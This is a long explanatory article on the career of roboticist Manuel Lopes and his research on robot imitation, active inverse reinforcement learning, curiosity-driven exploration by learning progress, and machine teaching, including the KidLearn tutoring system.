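# Manuel Lopes: career and research on robot learning, teaching and exploration

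## Who is Manuel Lopes, and how did his career develop?

Manuel Lopes is a Portuguese researcher in robotics and machine learning. He is an associate professor at Instituto Superior Técnico (IST), the engineering school of the University of Lisbon, and a member of INESC-ID, a computing research institute in Lisbon. He first worked on robots that learn tasks by watching people. He then studied learners that choose their own questions and experiments, and later the opposite problem, programs that choose what to show a learner. In 2020 he and his colleagues also published work on how AI systems affect people who do not use them.

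Other researchers share his name, and the HAL profile *Manuel Lopes*, in a French archive of research papers, mixes his robotics papers with their work on inks and organic light-emitting diodes. The CSAuthors bibliography *Manuel Lopes* is cleaner. It lists at least 80 of his papers from 2001 to 2025, and its early entries match the records of his former institute in Lisbon.

### Lisbon, 2000–2009

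The first paper on that list describes ISocRob ("Intelligent Society of Robots"), the team that Instituto Superior Técnico (IST) entered in RoboCup 2001, the robot football world cup. According to the *Manuel Lopes* page of IST's Institute for Systems and Robotics (ISR-Lisboa), he also worked on RESCUE (2000–2004), a project on how rescue robots navigate together. The page also lists his work on MIRROR (2001–2004), a European project on mirror neurons, the brain cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same. His own *Past Projects* page at IST still offers a Windows remote control program for Lego's programmable brick, under the heading of reinforcement learning and toy robots.

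Lopes took his PhD at IST in 2006, in the computer vision laboratory that José Santos-Victor had founded there. In 2005 he was also affiliated with the polytechnic in Setúbal, south of Lisbon. His thesis, *A Developmental Roadmap for Learning by Imitation in Robots* (2006), shares its title with a 2007 journal article in which Lopes and Santos-Victor argued that people will have to show household robots what to do, because nobody can program them in advance for every task. A demonstration, an example of correct behaviour that a teacher gives a learner, is easy to give but hard for a robot to copy. Even copying someone who lays a table requires seeing, reaching and grasping, each of which is a research problem in its own right. Lopes and Santos-Victor based their solution on infants, who acquire such skills in a rough order and use the earlier ones to learn the later. Their robot would learn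 about its own body first, then objects, then other people.

The robot was Baltazar, a humanoid torso with two cameras, an arm and a hand. *A Developmental Roadmap for Task Learning by Imitation in Humanoid Robots* (Lopes, Bernardino and Santos-Victor, 2005) lists 14 degrees of freedom: four in the head, six in the arm and four in the hand, where four motors drive eleven joints.

At the first stage Baltazar moves its arm about at random while its head follows the hand, and a regression method fits a map between arm positions and head positions. The difficulty is that an arm has more joints than it needs. A person can hold a wrist still and swing the elbow, and so can a humanoid robot, which means that many postures produce the same picture of the hand. Lopes and Santos-Victor write the hand's position in the image as $I = f(n, r)$, where $n$ is a minimal set of joints that can put the hand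 anywhere in the image and $r$ is the surplus. The function $f$ has no inverse, and a standard learning method that looks for one fails on inconsistent data. Their way out is to treat the surplus joints as an input:

$$n = g(I, r)$$

For a given target and $r$, the problem is now well posed. The robot can still choose $r$ by a second criterion, such as keeping every joint near the middle of its range. In a test with four arm joints and joint movements of up to 0.5 radians, the hand ended about 0.03 radians off target.

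Objects come next. When both eyes fix on an object, two neck angles and the angle between the eyes give its position, and the robot stores those numbers as a map of what lies within reach. To grasp something, it first uses the body map to bring the hand close, with no visual correction. That leaves an error of about 8 cm, too much for most grasps. From there the cameras steer, and for this the robot needs to know how a small joint movement $\Delta\theta$ shifts the hand in the image ($\Delta y$). The relation is a matrix, $J$, and Baltazar corrects its estimate of $J$ after every movement:

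$$\hat J(t+1) = \hat J(t) + \alpha \, \frac{(\Delta y - \hat J(t)\Delta\theta)\,\Delta\theta^T}{\Delta\theta^T \Delta\theta}$$

The bracketed term is the difference between the observed and predicted shifts, and $\alpha$ (0.1 in the grasping runs) sets how much of that difference each update corrects. In tests that Lopes ran with Nicolas Mansard and François Chaumette, updating the matrix at every video frame worked better than calculating it from the robot's geometry. Adding a second task midway disturbed the first by 20 to 30 pixels, and the methods that learned online removed this error in about 30 steps.

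In the third stage, the robot watches a person and first converts the camera image into the view it would have of its own body making the same movement. The body map can then supply the motor commands. This is enough to copy a wave, but tasks with objects need a different method, because hands hide the things they hold and the exact path of the arm hardly matters. For these tasks, the program tracks the objects and marks only a grasp, when an object starts to move or disappears behind the hand, and a release, when the object lies still while the hand moves away. In a 234-frame video demonstration, it picked out the relevant moments as the video ran, and Baltazar then put the objects in the same order as the person had.

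The last step of that run anticipated the later work. The person moved an object without changing the order, so a robot that copied only the order would have done nothing. Lopes and Santos-Victor had Baltazar copy the absolute position instead, using a rule they had written by hand for what counted as "the same task".

The evidence for the roadmap is uneven. Lopes and Santos-Victor measured reaching and visual control, but for imitation they show example runs without a success rate. The vision system was simple and relied largely on colour, and all positions lay in one vertical plane. The robot did not decide when to move to the next stage. Lopes and Santos-Victor call the division into stages a pragmatic choice and close by asking what should trigger development and when a system is ready to move on.

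Lopes also helped design the hardware in these years. He co-wrote the 2004 paper on Baltazar's torso and a 2006 paper on the head of iCub, the humanoid that the European project RobotCub (2004–2010) developed as an open platform for research on cognitive development.

### From objects to goals

An affordance is what an object lets an agent do with it, and the Lisbon group modelled it as a relation between object, action and effect. The lead author on this work was Luis Montesano, a roboticist who by 2010 was at the University of Zaragoza. *Modeling Affordances using Bayesian networks* (2007) and the journal paper *Learning Object Affordances* (2008), both by Montesano, Lopes and colleagues, represent the relation as a Bayesian network, a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows mark direct dependence, with probabilities attached to each node. The nodes stand for the robot's actions,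 the object's features and the effects. The robot learns the network by acting on objects and recording what happens, so nobody has to specify beforehand which features matter. If an object's colour makes no difference to how it moves, the data will not support an arrow from colour to movement. Montesano and his co-authors evaluated the method on a real humanoid robot.

The attraction of a network over a plain predictor is that it runs in more than one direction. Given an action $A$ and an object $O$, it yields the probability of an effect $E$. Given an object and a wanted effect, it picks out an action. And given an object and an observed effect, Bayes' rule recovers what somebody probably did:

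$$P(A \mid O, E) \propto P(E \mid A, O)\, P(A \mid O)$$

Suppose a ball rolls away after 90% of taps and 10% of grasps. A robot that sees the ball roll, and had no prior reason to expect one action over the other, should assign a 90% probability to a tap.

In *Affordance-based imitation learning in robots* (2007), Lopes, Melo and Montesano had a robot use affordances it had already learned to recognise a human demonstration and infer the task behind it. Lopes explains on his research page at Instituto Superior Técnico (IST) that a robot with such a model need not follow the demonstrator's hand, because the effects on the objects are enough. But a robot that has learned the wrong effects for a tap will also misread the person, and the three researchers treat this dependence on the model as a central problem of the approach. The group later moved the affordance work to iCub's software, and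 ISRWiki's *Affordance imitation* page documents a demonstration at the RobotCub review of January 2010. Francisco Melo, a specialist in reinforcement learning who finished his doctorate at IST in 2007 and is now a professor there, became one of Lopes's most regular co-authors.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the standard mathematical way to infer a task from behaviour. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation, or state. A reward function defines the task's goal by giving each state or action a number for how good it is. Reinforcement learning ordinarily starts with rewards and looks for a good policy, whereas IRL works out the reward function that explains someone's observed behaviour. A robot can then use that reward function to find its own policy, which helps when its arm is not built like the teacher's.

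Several reward functions usually fit the same demonstration, though, and either the learner or the teacher can help reduce that ambiguity. In active learning, the learner chooses which example, answer or experiment it gets next. Lopes, Melo and Montesano brought active learning to IRL in 2009. In machine teaching, the teacher picks the examples from which a given learner will learn a known target fastest. Lopes began working on this in 2012 with Maya Cakmak, a robotics researcher who had already compared forms of robot social learning at Georgia Tech in *Computational Benefits of Social Learning Mechanisms* (2009), written with DePalma and Thomaz.

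Even a learner that has identified the goal must settle how much of the demonstration to copy. Children reproduce an odd movement in one situation and ignore it in another. Psychologists speak of emulation when an observer reproduces the result, and of imitation when the observer also reproduces the manner, so far as it looks intended. Lopes, Melo and colleagues, in *A computational model of social-learning mechanisms* (2009), tried to get both out of one mechanism. Santos-Victor and the psychologist Ben Kenward of Uppsala University were the other authors. Their simulated observer scores every available action three times. $Q_B$ reflects its own preferences, mainly for saving effort. $Q_E$ measures how well the action reproduces the final state of the demonstration. $Q_I$ measures how well it serves the demonstrator's probable goal, which the program finds by listing the possible goals and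 calculating how likely each would be to give rise to the behaviour. The observer follows the weighted sum

$$Q_{out} = \lambda_B Q_B + \lambda_E Q_E + \lambda_I Q_I$$

where the weights are positive and add up to one.

In the smallest example, actions A and B both lead from state X to state Y. The demonstrator uses A, but the observer prefers B. B scores 1 and A scores 0 on preference, and both score 1 on the result. A scores 1 and B scores 0 on the inferred goal, because the demonstrator could have used B but did not. The weighted totals are $\lambda_E + \lambda_I$ for A and $\lambda_E + \lambda_B$ for B, so the observer copies A exactly when $\lambda_I$ is larger than $\lambda_B$. Two observers with the same knowledge can therefore respond differently to the same demonstration if their weights differ.

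In the model, imitation depends on the situation as well as the weights. In an experiment that György Gergely and colleagues published in 2002, infants watched an adult switch on a light panel with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69% of the infants used their own foreheads, compared with 21% when she was holding a blanket around her. In the model, an adult whose hands are busy has no alternative, so her using her forehead gives no information about her goal. Lopes and his co-authors ran the simulation 1,000 times per condition, and the observer copied the forehead more often in the hands-free condition at every setting that gave the inferred goal any weight. Infants also copy the way a toy mouse hops across a table, but much less when the mouse ends up in a toy house. The simulation reproduced this pattern too, except when the final result had almost no weight.

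These matches are in direction, not in exact percentages. The authors propose no method for setting the weights, and they supplied the possible states, transitions and baseline preferences themselves. The simulations therefore show that the mechanism could produce what the infants did, but not that infants use it. The authors said they hoped biologists and psychologists might use the model to plan new experiments.

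### Plymouth and Bordeaux

Lopes was a lecturer at the University of Plymouth from 2009 to 2010. A biography by LUMLIS, the Lisbon unit of the European machine-learning network ELLIS, also mentions a research post at VTT, Finland's technical research centre, but gives no dates for it.

In 2010 Inria, the French national institute for computer science, recruited Lopes to a permanent research post at the CR1 grade, according to an evaluation of his team there (Inria, 2017). The team was Flowers, in Bordeaux, which Pierre-Yves Oudeyer had headed since 2008 (Oudeyer, *Academic and Collective Responsibilities*). Oudeyer studies curiosity and development in robots and people.

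Flowers was a natural place for Lopes, given his roadmap. Its researchers also modelled robots on infant development and wanted them to learn simple skills before hard ones. In Lisbon the engineers had fixed the order of skills, whereas in Bordeaux the robot was to find it by practising what it was currently getting better at. This is one possible answer to the question Lopes and Santos-Victor had ended with, and much of Lopes's research on curiosity dates from these years. He also worked on teaching, and from 2013 he and Oudeyer led KidLearn, a project on tutoring software that adapts exercises to each child.

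Lopes continued to work on robots that learn from people. In 2011, he and Martin Mason reported on a robot that adapts to its user over repeated interactions until it can act on its own initiative. The same year, he, Thomas Cederborg and Oudeyer presented a system that learns a task from a teacher's feedback while still learning what the teacher's words mean.

Lopes drew on both strands in 3rdHand, a four-year European project that he coordinated from 1 October 2013. Factory robots of the time mostly ran a few fixed routines, making the same product hundreds of thousands of times. According to the project description on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, the only common interaction between robot and worker was the emergency stop button. Reprogramming was so expensive that small batches were unprofitable. Lopes and his partners proposed a semi-autonomous robot assistant that would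 serve as a worker's third hand. An untrained person could instruct it by showing and telling it what to do. It would apply what it learned in one task to the next and ask for help when it lacked the necessary skills. As a test case, a person and the robot would assemble an IKEA-like shelf together.

According to the 3rdHandRobot project brochure, *Semi-Autonomous 3rd Hand*, four institutions shared the work. Inria was responsible for human–robot interaction and social learning, the University of Innsbruck for perception, the Technical University of Darmstadt for motor control and optimisation, and Stuttgart for learning, planning and inference.

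By the end of the first year, according to CORDIS's *Publishable summary*, the partners had recorded several assembly tasks in detail and written algorithms that divide such recordings into steps. They also had methods for detecting a co-worker's intentions and for representing an assembly task at a high level, but were still some way from a working assistant. The CORDIS description and the first-year summary describe the shelf as a goal, the brochure mentions only a collaborative assembly task, and none of the three gives a result. Lopes's publications from 2015 to 2018 show where the research went. They cover programming robots by demonstration and feedback, learning the preferences of human partners, making robot movements easy for people to interpret, and planning joint work to reduce postural strain on the person.

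### Back in Lisbon

The year of his return is unclear from public records. He was probably still in Bordeaux in late 2013, since the 3rdHand brochure gives an Inria address for him. By December 2016, Inria's evaluation lists him as an associate researcher of Flowers and a professor in Lisbon "through Inria detachment", the French arrangement that lets a public employee take a post elsewhere and keep the old status. So he moved while 3rdHand was still running. It is unclear whether the secondment continues. The CSAuthors bibliography marks Inria as a former affiliation, but Loop's *Manuel C. Lopes* profile still lists it beside his main post, associate professor at IST.

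In Lisbon he has continued the research on teaching algorithms and published the two 2020 papers on the adoption of AI. He also published papers on waste collection in 2023 and 2024, on where to place sensors and how to schedule emptying the bins. Since 2021 he has published on software agents that test how a game or other program feels to its users, and in 2024 he published on generating game levels from a description of the experience a player should have.

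## How can a learning machine choose what to ask or try next?

Demonstrations take a teacher's time, and a teacher who cannot see what the robot has already learned will give some that the robot doesn't need. In *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) let the robot choose what to ask. The robot starts from a few demonstrations, works out which reward functions could explain them, and asks the teacher what to do in the state where those candidates disagree most. This was the first active learning method for inverse reinforcement learning.

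### Asking where the candidates disagree

Suppose a robot is in a corridor that ends in a junction, and it thinks the goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Asking what to do in the corridor wouldn't help, because the robot should go forward in either case. It should ask at the junction, where the correct turn depends on which side the goal is on.

To do this in general, the program needs a model of the teacher. For a reward function $r$, let $Q^*_r(x,a)$ be the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $x$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. The model assumes that the teacher picks $a$ with probability

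$$P(a \mid x, r) = \frac{e^{\eta Q^*_r(x,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\eta Q^*_r(x,b)}}$$

So the teacher usually chooses well but sometimes makes mistakes, and small mistakes are more likely than serious ones. The constant $\eta$ represents the robot's confidence in the teacher. If it is low, one odd action is only weak evidence against an otherwise good explanation.

Bayes' rule then turns the demonstrations $D$ into a probability for every reward function. There are far too many to list, so the program draws a sample in which the probable ones turn up more often, and computes the best policy for each. For each state and action, it looks at the probability that each of these policies gives to the action and sorts the values into $K$ bins. If $\mu_{xa}(k)$ is the share of policies that land in bin $k$, the disagreement in state $x$ is the entropy, averaged over the actions:

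$$\bar H(x) = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a}\sum_{k}\mu_{xa}(k)\log \mu_{xa}(k)$$

In the corridor, every policy gives "forward" a probability of 1 and "back" a probability of 0, so all the values for an action fall into one bin and the entropy is 0 bits. At the junction, half the policies give "left" a probability of 1 and half give it 0. The same is true of "right", so the average entropy is 1 bit. The robot asks about the state with the highest average entropy, adds the answer to $D$ and starts again.

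The formula measures disagreement about actions, although the robot is trying to learn a reward function. The robot can therefore learn exactly what to do without identifying the reward function, and asking more questions about actions would not help identify it.

The teacher model also allows for wrong answers. If the teacher at the junction is right 90% of the time and answers "left", the robot becomes 90% confident in that answer and the entropy there falls to 0.47 bits. A second "left" raises its confidence to nearly 99%. But this calculation holds only if the teacher's mistakes are independent. A teacher who has misremembered where the goal is will give the same wrong answer twice, and the robot will become confident in the wrong direction.

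Lopes and colleagues tested the method in simulation. In the smallest test, the robot moves along a line of 21 positions from −1 to 1 and has to find a curve's peak, at 0.15. The first demonstrations cover three positions at each end and show only that the peak lies between them. The program then queried 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, roughly following the bisection method, although nobody had programmed it to do so. It had the right policy by the fifth round.

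On a 15×15 grid where only the goal's position was unknown, the program needed about a third as many demonstrations as random questioning to reach the same accuracy, averaged over 50 trials. On a 10×10 grid where every square could have its own unrelated reward, it had no clear advantage over random questioning.

 

When the task has a single goal, the teacher's answer in one square narrows down the right action in many others. For example, if the teacher goes east, the goal is not to the west. But if the rewards in different squares are unrelated, each answer applies to only one square, and the robot has to ask about every square, whatever the order. To choose good questions, the robot therefore needs to know in advance what kinds of task are possible.

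The other limit is computation, because the program must solve a planning problem for each sampled reward function before it can compare policies. In a grid of 100 states, the full method needed about 12,000 samples. Lopes and colleagues also offer a shortcut that finds the single most probable reward function and samples only around it, which cut the number of planning problems to about 70. But the shortcut can miss a rival explanation further away. The corridor has two equally good explanations, so a search that stays close to "left" might never find disagreement at the junction.

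In *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (2011), Cohn, Durfee and Singh raised a different objection, that entropy measures how unsure the robot is about a state even if the robot may never go there or a mistake there would be harmless. Their alternative calculates, for each question and each possible answer, how much the robot's plan would improve from its current position. They compared the two methods on a 21×21 grid with rewarding and penalised regions, allowing five questions. When only the near future mattered, the entropy method did about as well as random questions because it asked about distant squares. At the setting Lopes and colleagues had used, the alternative did better from the second question to the fourth. At one longer horizon the entropy method did better on the last two questions, but at the longest it fell behind again. The objection therefore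 mostly holds, but choosing the better questions takes much more computing, so Cohn and colleagues recommended a hybrid for when computing time is short.

A robot also cannot always put its teacher in an arbitrary state. Lopes's 2011 slides, *Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a variant that treats the entropy as a reward, plans a path through the most uncertain states, and asks for a demonstration along the whole path.

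### How many questions are enough?

The 2009 method came without any guarantee on the number of questions. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied one for a modified algorithm, GBS-IRL. It works like a guessing game in which a good question eliminates many candidates at once. Each candidate $h$ scores the best action in a state as $+1$ and every other action as $-1$. With $p(h)$ as the current probability of a candidate, the strength of the prediction in state $x$ is

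$$W(p,x) = \max_a \sum_h p(h)\,h(x,a)$$

In the corridor this is 1, since both candidates favour "forward", and at the junction it is 0. The program normally asks where $W$ is lowest. If two neighbouring groups of states have strong but conflicting predictions, it picks one at random. After an answer, it lowers the weight of the candidates that disagree with it but doesn't rule them out, because the teacher may have made a mistake.

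Melo and Lopes prove that, with $|H|$ candidates, the chance of still having the wrong one after $t$ answers is at most $|H|(1-\lambda)^t$. To be right with probability $1-\delta$, the robot therefore needs at most about

$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{|H|}{\delta}$$

answers, where $\lambda$ depends on how informative the available questions are and how reliable the teacher is. Take 500 candidates, two actions per state, a teacher who errs 10% of the time and a robot that assumes 20%. At best $\lambda$ is then about 0.094, and 95% certainty takes just under 100 answers. Doubling the number of candidates adds only seven or so.

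The assumptions are demanding. Every candidate must prescribe a single best action in each state, the robot must overestimate the teacher's error rate, and it must be possible to get from any group of states to any other by steps across which only one candidate's prescribed action changes. This last condition fails if every policy is possible, and on a 10×10 grid with four actions there are about $10^{60}$ policies. Melo, Lopes and Ferreira (2010), in *Analysis of inverse reinforcement learning with perturbed demonstrations*, had already shown that each of these policies has a reward function that fits it, so the robot must sample every state. This explains the disappointing grid results of 2009.

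In simulation, GBS-IRL needed far fewer answers than the bound suggests. With 500 candidate rewards and a 10% error rate, it took about 10 answers to identify the correct reward in a driving task with 16,875 states, and about 20 in a maze with 900. The maze was harder despite being smaller, perhaps because its only reward was at the goal and many candidates led to similar behaviour. The tests favoured the method, since the correct reward was always among the 500. The bound does not explain the results, because some states in the test problems had several best actions and the robot knew the exact error rate. Under those conditions $\lambda$ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. A rival method that also chose queries by disagreement did about as well, except that its performance fell more as the number of actions grew.

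### When the robot does not know what the teacher's signals mean

All of this assumes the robot understands the answers. People say "good", "OK" or "no no", and some comment on the last action while others name the next one. Lopes's 2011 system with Cederborg and Oudeyer had to learn these habits along with the task. In the test Lopes describes, a robot with six actions had to find out which object to pick up and where to take it. It tried an action, and the user responded. The robot knew eight of the 16 symbols the user might produce.

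The robot can assume a task and work out what the signals would then have to mean. Suppose it hears "blip" when it goes left at the junction and "blop" when it goes right. "Blip" means yes if the goal is on the left and no if the goal is on the right. Both readings fit, so the robot can't locate the goal from the junction alone, although that was the best place to ask a teacher whose language it knew. Going forward in the corridor is correct under either reading, so if the robot hears "blip" after a step forward there, it learns that "blip" means yes and can go back to the junction to find out which side the goal is on.

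Jonathan Grizou, then a doctoral student in the Flowers team, applied this reasoning to brain signals with Lopes, Oudeyer and others. A brain–computer interface normally needs a calibration session, in which the user produces signals of known meaning so that a program can learn to decode them. In *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* (2014), Grizou and his co-authors left that session out. Their program compared the possible targets and chose the one that made the most sense of the recorded signals. Four people used it to bring an agent in a virtual world to a target. This shows that the approach can work with signals this noisy, but four users are too few to estimate reliably how often it would fail.

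### Exploring by measured progress

Without a teacher, a robot has to decide which actions to try. A standard method is to count how often it has tried each one. R-MAX, an algorithm from 2002, treats an action in a given state as unknown until the agent has tried it $m$ times. Until then, it plans as if the action led to the highest possible reward, so the agent favors actions it has not tried enough. But $m$ is fixed in advance and has to be large enough for the worst case. Lopes, Lang and colleagues calculate in *Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress* (2012) that a world of 10 states and five actions can require more than a million tries of each action.

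They replaced the count with learning progress, the measured recent improvement of the learner. Let $D$ be the recorded outcomes of an action in a state, and $D^{-k}$ the same record without the last $k$ outcomes. $CV$ is the error in predicting each outcome from the others. Progress is the amount by which the latest experience reduced that error:

$$\hat\zeta = CV(D^{-k}) - CV(D)$$

When progress in predicting an action's result falls below a threshold, the agent treats the action as known. This works even for an action that leads to one of two places at random, because progress on it drops to zero. An agent that pursued large errors instead would try that action forever, since practice can't make it predictable.

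Progress is a difference between two noisy estimates, though, so a few unlucky outcomes can make it look as if learning has stopped. Lopes and colleagues therefore add a safety margin and use $\zeta = \hat\zeta + \alpha\sqrt{\nu}$, where $\nu$ measures how much the individual prediction errors vary. But in the published formula, $\nu$ does not shrink as data accumulate when outcomes are random with unequal odds, so with a strict threshold the agent would never count such an action as known. This seems hard to reconcile with their proof that the new version of R-MAX keeps the old one's efficiency guarantee in an unchanging world.

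They ran three experiments in a world of 25 states, with 20 runs each. When R-MAX and a Bayesian method had correct settings, they and their progress-based versions all found the best policy, though the progress-based versions took moderately more steps. When the settings were wrong, only the progress-based versions found it. In the last experiment, the effects of actions in one state changed after 900 steps. The counting methods had already marked that state as known and could not recover, whereas the progress-based methods resumed exploring because their predictions were improving again. The agent kept passing through the changed state because it was on the best path. It would not have detected a change in a state it had stopped visiting, because it would have collected no new data there.

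Chartouny, Nadal and Khamassi (2024), in *[∼Re] Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress*, independently tried several readings of the experiments and tuned the parameters for each, but reproduced only some of these results because the original paper left out details of the protocol.

### The strategic student

In 2012, Lopes and Oudeyer asked the same question at a larger scale. They considered how a student with limited time and several topics to learn should divide that time among them to get the highest average score.

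If every topic has diminishing returns, the greedy rule of spending the next hour where it gains most is enough. Suppose successive hours of maths add 10, 5 and 2 points, and hours of history add 8, 6 and 3. With three hours, the greedy student gains 10, 8 and 6 points, and no other plan beats that total of 24. But the greedy student would never start a language that yields nothing for two hours and 40 points in the third. Lopes and Oudeyer showed that the problem has an efficient solution only under conditions like diminishing returns (submodularity). For other cases they turned to a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that balances trying options out against using the best one so far. According to Oudeyer's project page *Active learning and artificial curiosity*, their version chooses by measured learning progress, and its options can include ways of learning as well as topics. The bandit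 has looser guarantees and can't predict the gain from the third hour of the language any better than the greedy student can, but it keeps sampling topics that look unpromising.

Suppose a robot practises three activities, and its success rate has recently stayed at 95% in the first, risen from 20% to 50% in the second, and stayed at 5% in the third. If it always practised its worst activity, it would choose the third and not improve. If it chose by learning progress, it would practise the second, the only one in which it is improving. If it follows progress 80% of the time and picks at random otherwise, it gives the second activity about 87% of its practice and the others about 7% each. The occasional attempts at the others matter because getting better at the second activity may make the third learnable.

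Real results are noisier than the numbers in such an example. If a robot succeeds half the time and isn't improving, its success rates in two batches of ten attempts will still differ by about 18 percentage points on average, by chance alone. Larger batches reduce this noise but make the robot slower to detect real change. Oudeyer's page describes estimating progress as highly challenging because progress differs between activities and shifts over time.

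In a 2013 review of curiosity and attention, Lopes, the neuroscientist Jacqueline Gottlieb, Oudeyer and Adrien Baranes considered whether animals do anything similar. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lopes and Montesano, 2014) cites this review for the view that curiosity is an intrinsic drive in most animals. The 2014 survey treats exploration, curiosity and questions to people as versions of one problem, in which an agent weighs what it could learn against the resources needed to learn it. More direct evidence on learning progress came from experiments between 2021 and 2024, in which people who could choose freely what to practise kept track of their own progress.

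### Learning progress in language-model agents

Later work also combined bandits with submodularity to train machine-learning models. *Bandit Guided Submodular Curriculum for Adaptive Subset Selection* (Chanda, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses a bandit to choose among several submodular rules for picking training examples, because there is no reliable measure of which examples are hard.

The Flowers team's recent *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) builds directly on the strategic student. It applies the 2012 bandit to a language-model agent with tens of thousands of possible goals, too many for the agent to measure its progress on each one by repeated attempts. Earlier systems relied on people to sort the goals into groups, so their performance depended on how good the groups were. MAGELLAN instead trains a copy of the agent's language model to predict the chance of success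 on any goal from its description, and measures progress as the difference between the current prediction and an earlier one. Because the model represents similar goals in similar ways, an attempt at growing one plant also updates the estimates for other plants.

The test took place in Little-Zoo, a text world where the agent picks things up, grows plants and feeds them to animals. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible and only about 25 involved raising a carnivore, which requires all the earlier skills. After 500,000 attempts, MAGELLAN was the only method without hand-made groups of goals to reach 90% success in every category. On goals the agent had never practised, its predictions were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately and 0.09 for one with hand-made groups.

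The language model had only 248 million parameters, and Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from Little-Zoo to open-ended learning in the real world. The hand-made groups also kept one advantage over MAGELLAN, because they put all the impossible goals in a single group that the agent could quickly discard. MAGELLAN had to search goal by goal whenever it was making no progress on any goal.

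## How should a teacher choose examples for a learner it does not fully know?

A learner that chooses its own questions does not know the answers, so it can only pick the question that looks most useful on average. A teacher knows the task and can choose the example that identifies it. In *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, Cakmak and Lopes (2012) presented the first machine teaching algorithm for tasks that take a series of actions, with an IRL robot as the learner. In the corridor with a junction, a teacher who knows that the goal is on the left should start at the junction and turn left, because the robot learns nothing from a demonstration that ends before the junction.

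### Ruling out reward functions

The algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the type of terrain, so the robot only has to learn the weights $w$. Let $\mu_a$ be the amount of each feature an agent can expect to meet if it takes action $a$ and then acts as well as possible, with later steps counting for less. If the teacher takes $a$ when $b$ was available, the robot can conclude that

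$$w \cdot (\mu_a - \mu_b) \ge 0$$

and discard every set of weights that violates this. To measure what is left, the algorithm draws many sets of weights at random and counts the share that fit all the demonstrations so far. It then tries each possible starting point, works out the demonstration that would follow, and adds the one that leaves the smallest share.

The greedy method, which chooses one demonstration at a time, may miss the best combination. But because demonstrations have diminishing returns, it always rules out at least 63% as many weights as the best set of the same size. Cakmak and Lopes's theorem mistakenly applies that factor to the share of weights that remains, which would make the greedy set better than the best one. The correct guarantee is still weak, since it allows more than a third of the weights to remain when the best set would leave almost none.

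In practice the algorithm did much better than that. One of the four test tasks was to reach a star on a map where crossing dark ground carried a larger penalty than crossing light ground. The algorithm needed a single demonstration, which started where the long light route was only just better than the short dark one. Taking the long route from there shows the robot how large the penalty for dark ground is. With randomly chosen starting points, the robot needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to do as well on two of the tasks, and about eight times as many on the other two.

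Brown and Niekum later improved the algorithm by allowing for different rewards that lead to the same behaviour. Their paper *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also points out that a robot that asks its own questions needs at least as many demonstrations as the smallest set that can teach the task.

### Can people learn to choose better examples?

Cakmak and Lopes then gave the same four tasks to 80 people recruited online. Each person taught one task by clicking on a square of the map. The program drew the best path from that square, so people only had to decide where to start. Half were asked only to choose the most informative paths. The other half were also advised to show every type of terrain and to start where the alternatives were also good options. The table gives the share of possible weights that the demonstrations did not rule out, with ten people in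 each group.

| Task | No advice | Advice | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two terrains, equal cost | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Two terrains, one much costlier | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.0006 |
| Two goals, equal value | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.035 |
| Two goals, one worth double | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.027 |

Five of the 40 people without advice chose an optimal set of demonstrations, compared with 17 of the 40 who had read it. The advice helped on average in every task, but with such small groups the drop in uncertainty is statistically significant only for the task with one costlier terrain. (The article's text instead names the task with two equal goals, but its figures contradict this.) Even with advice, people were far from the optimum. Some assumed that the longest path was the most informative, and others started too close to the goal.

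In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) tried practice with feedback instead of written advice. Twenty novices taught a small robot arm by rating eight of its movements on a slider. During practice, half of them could also see the ideal rating. On the skill they practised, reaching a point, this group's rating errors fell by 83% and the robot's path errors by 89%. The other group did not improve significantly.

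The guided group's rating errors still fell by 64% on a skill that nobody had practised, reaching a line. The abstract also presents a 70% fall in the robot's path errors as an effect of the training, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.27). Sun and colleagues suggest that several policies earn the same reward on this task, which would make the robot's path a poor measure of the teaching. The p-values for the ratings are also far smaller than ten people could produce, so the test seems to have counted every rating as a separate observation. Training clearly helped people teach the practised skill, but the benefit for robots learning a new one is unproven.

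### KidLearn: choosing exercises by progress

A teacher can know the learning algorithm of an IRL robot but not that of a schoolchild. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Clement, Lopes and colleagues, 2013) describes KidLearn, which teaches without a detailed model of the pupil. It applies the strategic student's rule from the teacher's side, offering the exercises on which a child is currently improving. Its game teaches seven- and eight-year-olds to break up numbers by handling money. The child buys one or two objects with notes and coins, or plays the shopkeeper and gives change. Paying 5 euros is easier than paying 7 because there is a 5-euro note, while 7 euros takes at least two notes or coins.

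The simpler of their two algorithms is ZPDES, short for "Zone of Proximal Development and Empirical Success". It looks at a child's last $d$ attempts at an exercise and subtracts the success rate in the older half from the rate in the newer half. A child who got one out of four right and then three out of four has a progress score $r$ of 0.5. The algorithm keeps a weight for each exercise and updates it after every attempt:

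$$w_a \leftarrow \beta w_a + \eta r$$

Here $\beta$ makes old progress fade and $\eta$ sets the influence of new progress. The algorithm then offers exercise $a$ with probability

$$p_a = (1-\gamma)\frac{w_a}{\sum_b w_b} + \gamma\,\xi$$

where $\gamma$ is the share of random choices and $\xi$ is the same for every exercise.

With dozens of exercises, a bandit algorithm would take too long to try them all and would keep jumping between easy and hard ones. A teacher therefore specifies each exercise's prerequisites, and the algorithm chooses only among exercises the child is ready for. When the child succeeds often enough, the algorithm unlocks a harder exercise. If the child makes no progress, it can set the harder exercise aside and unlock a different type.

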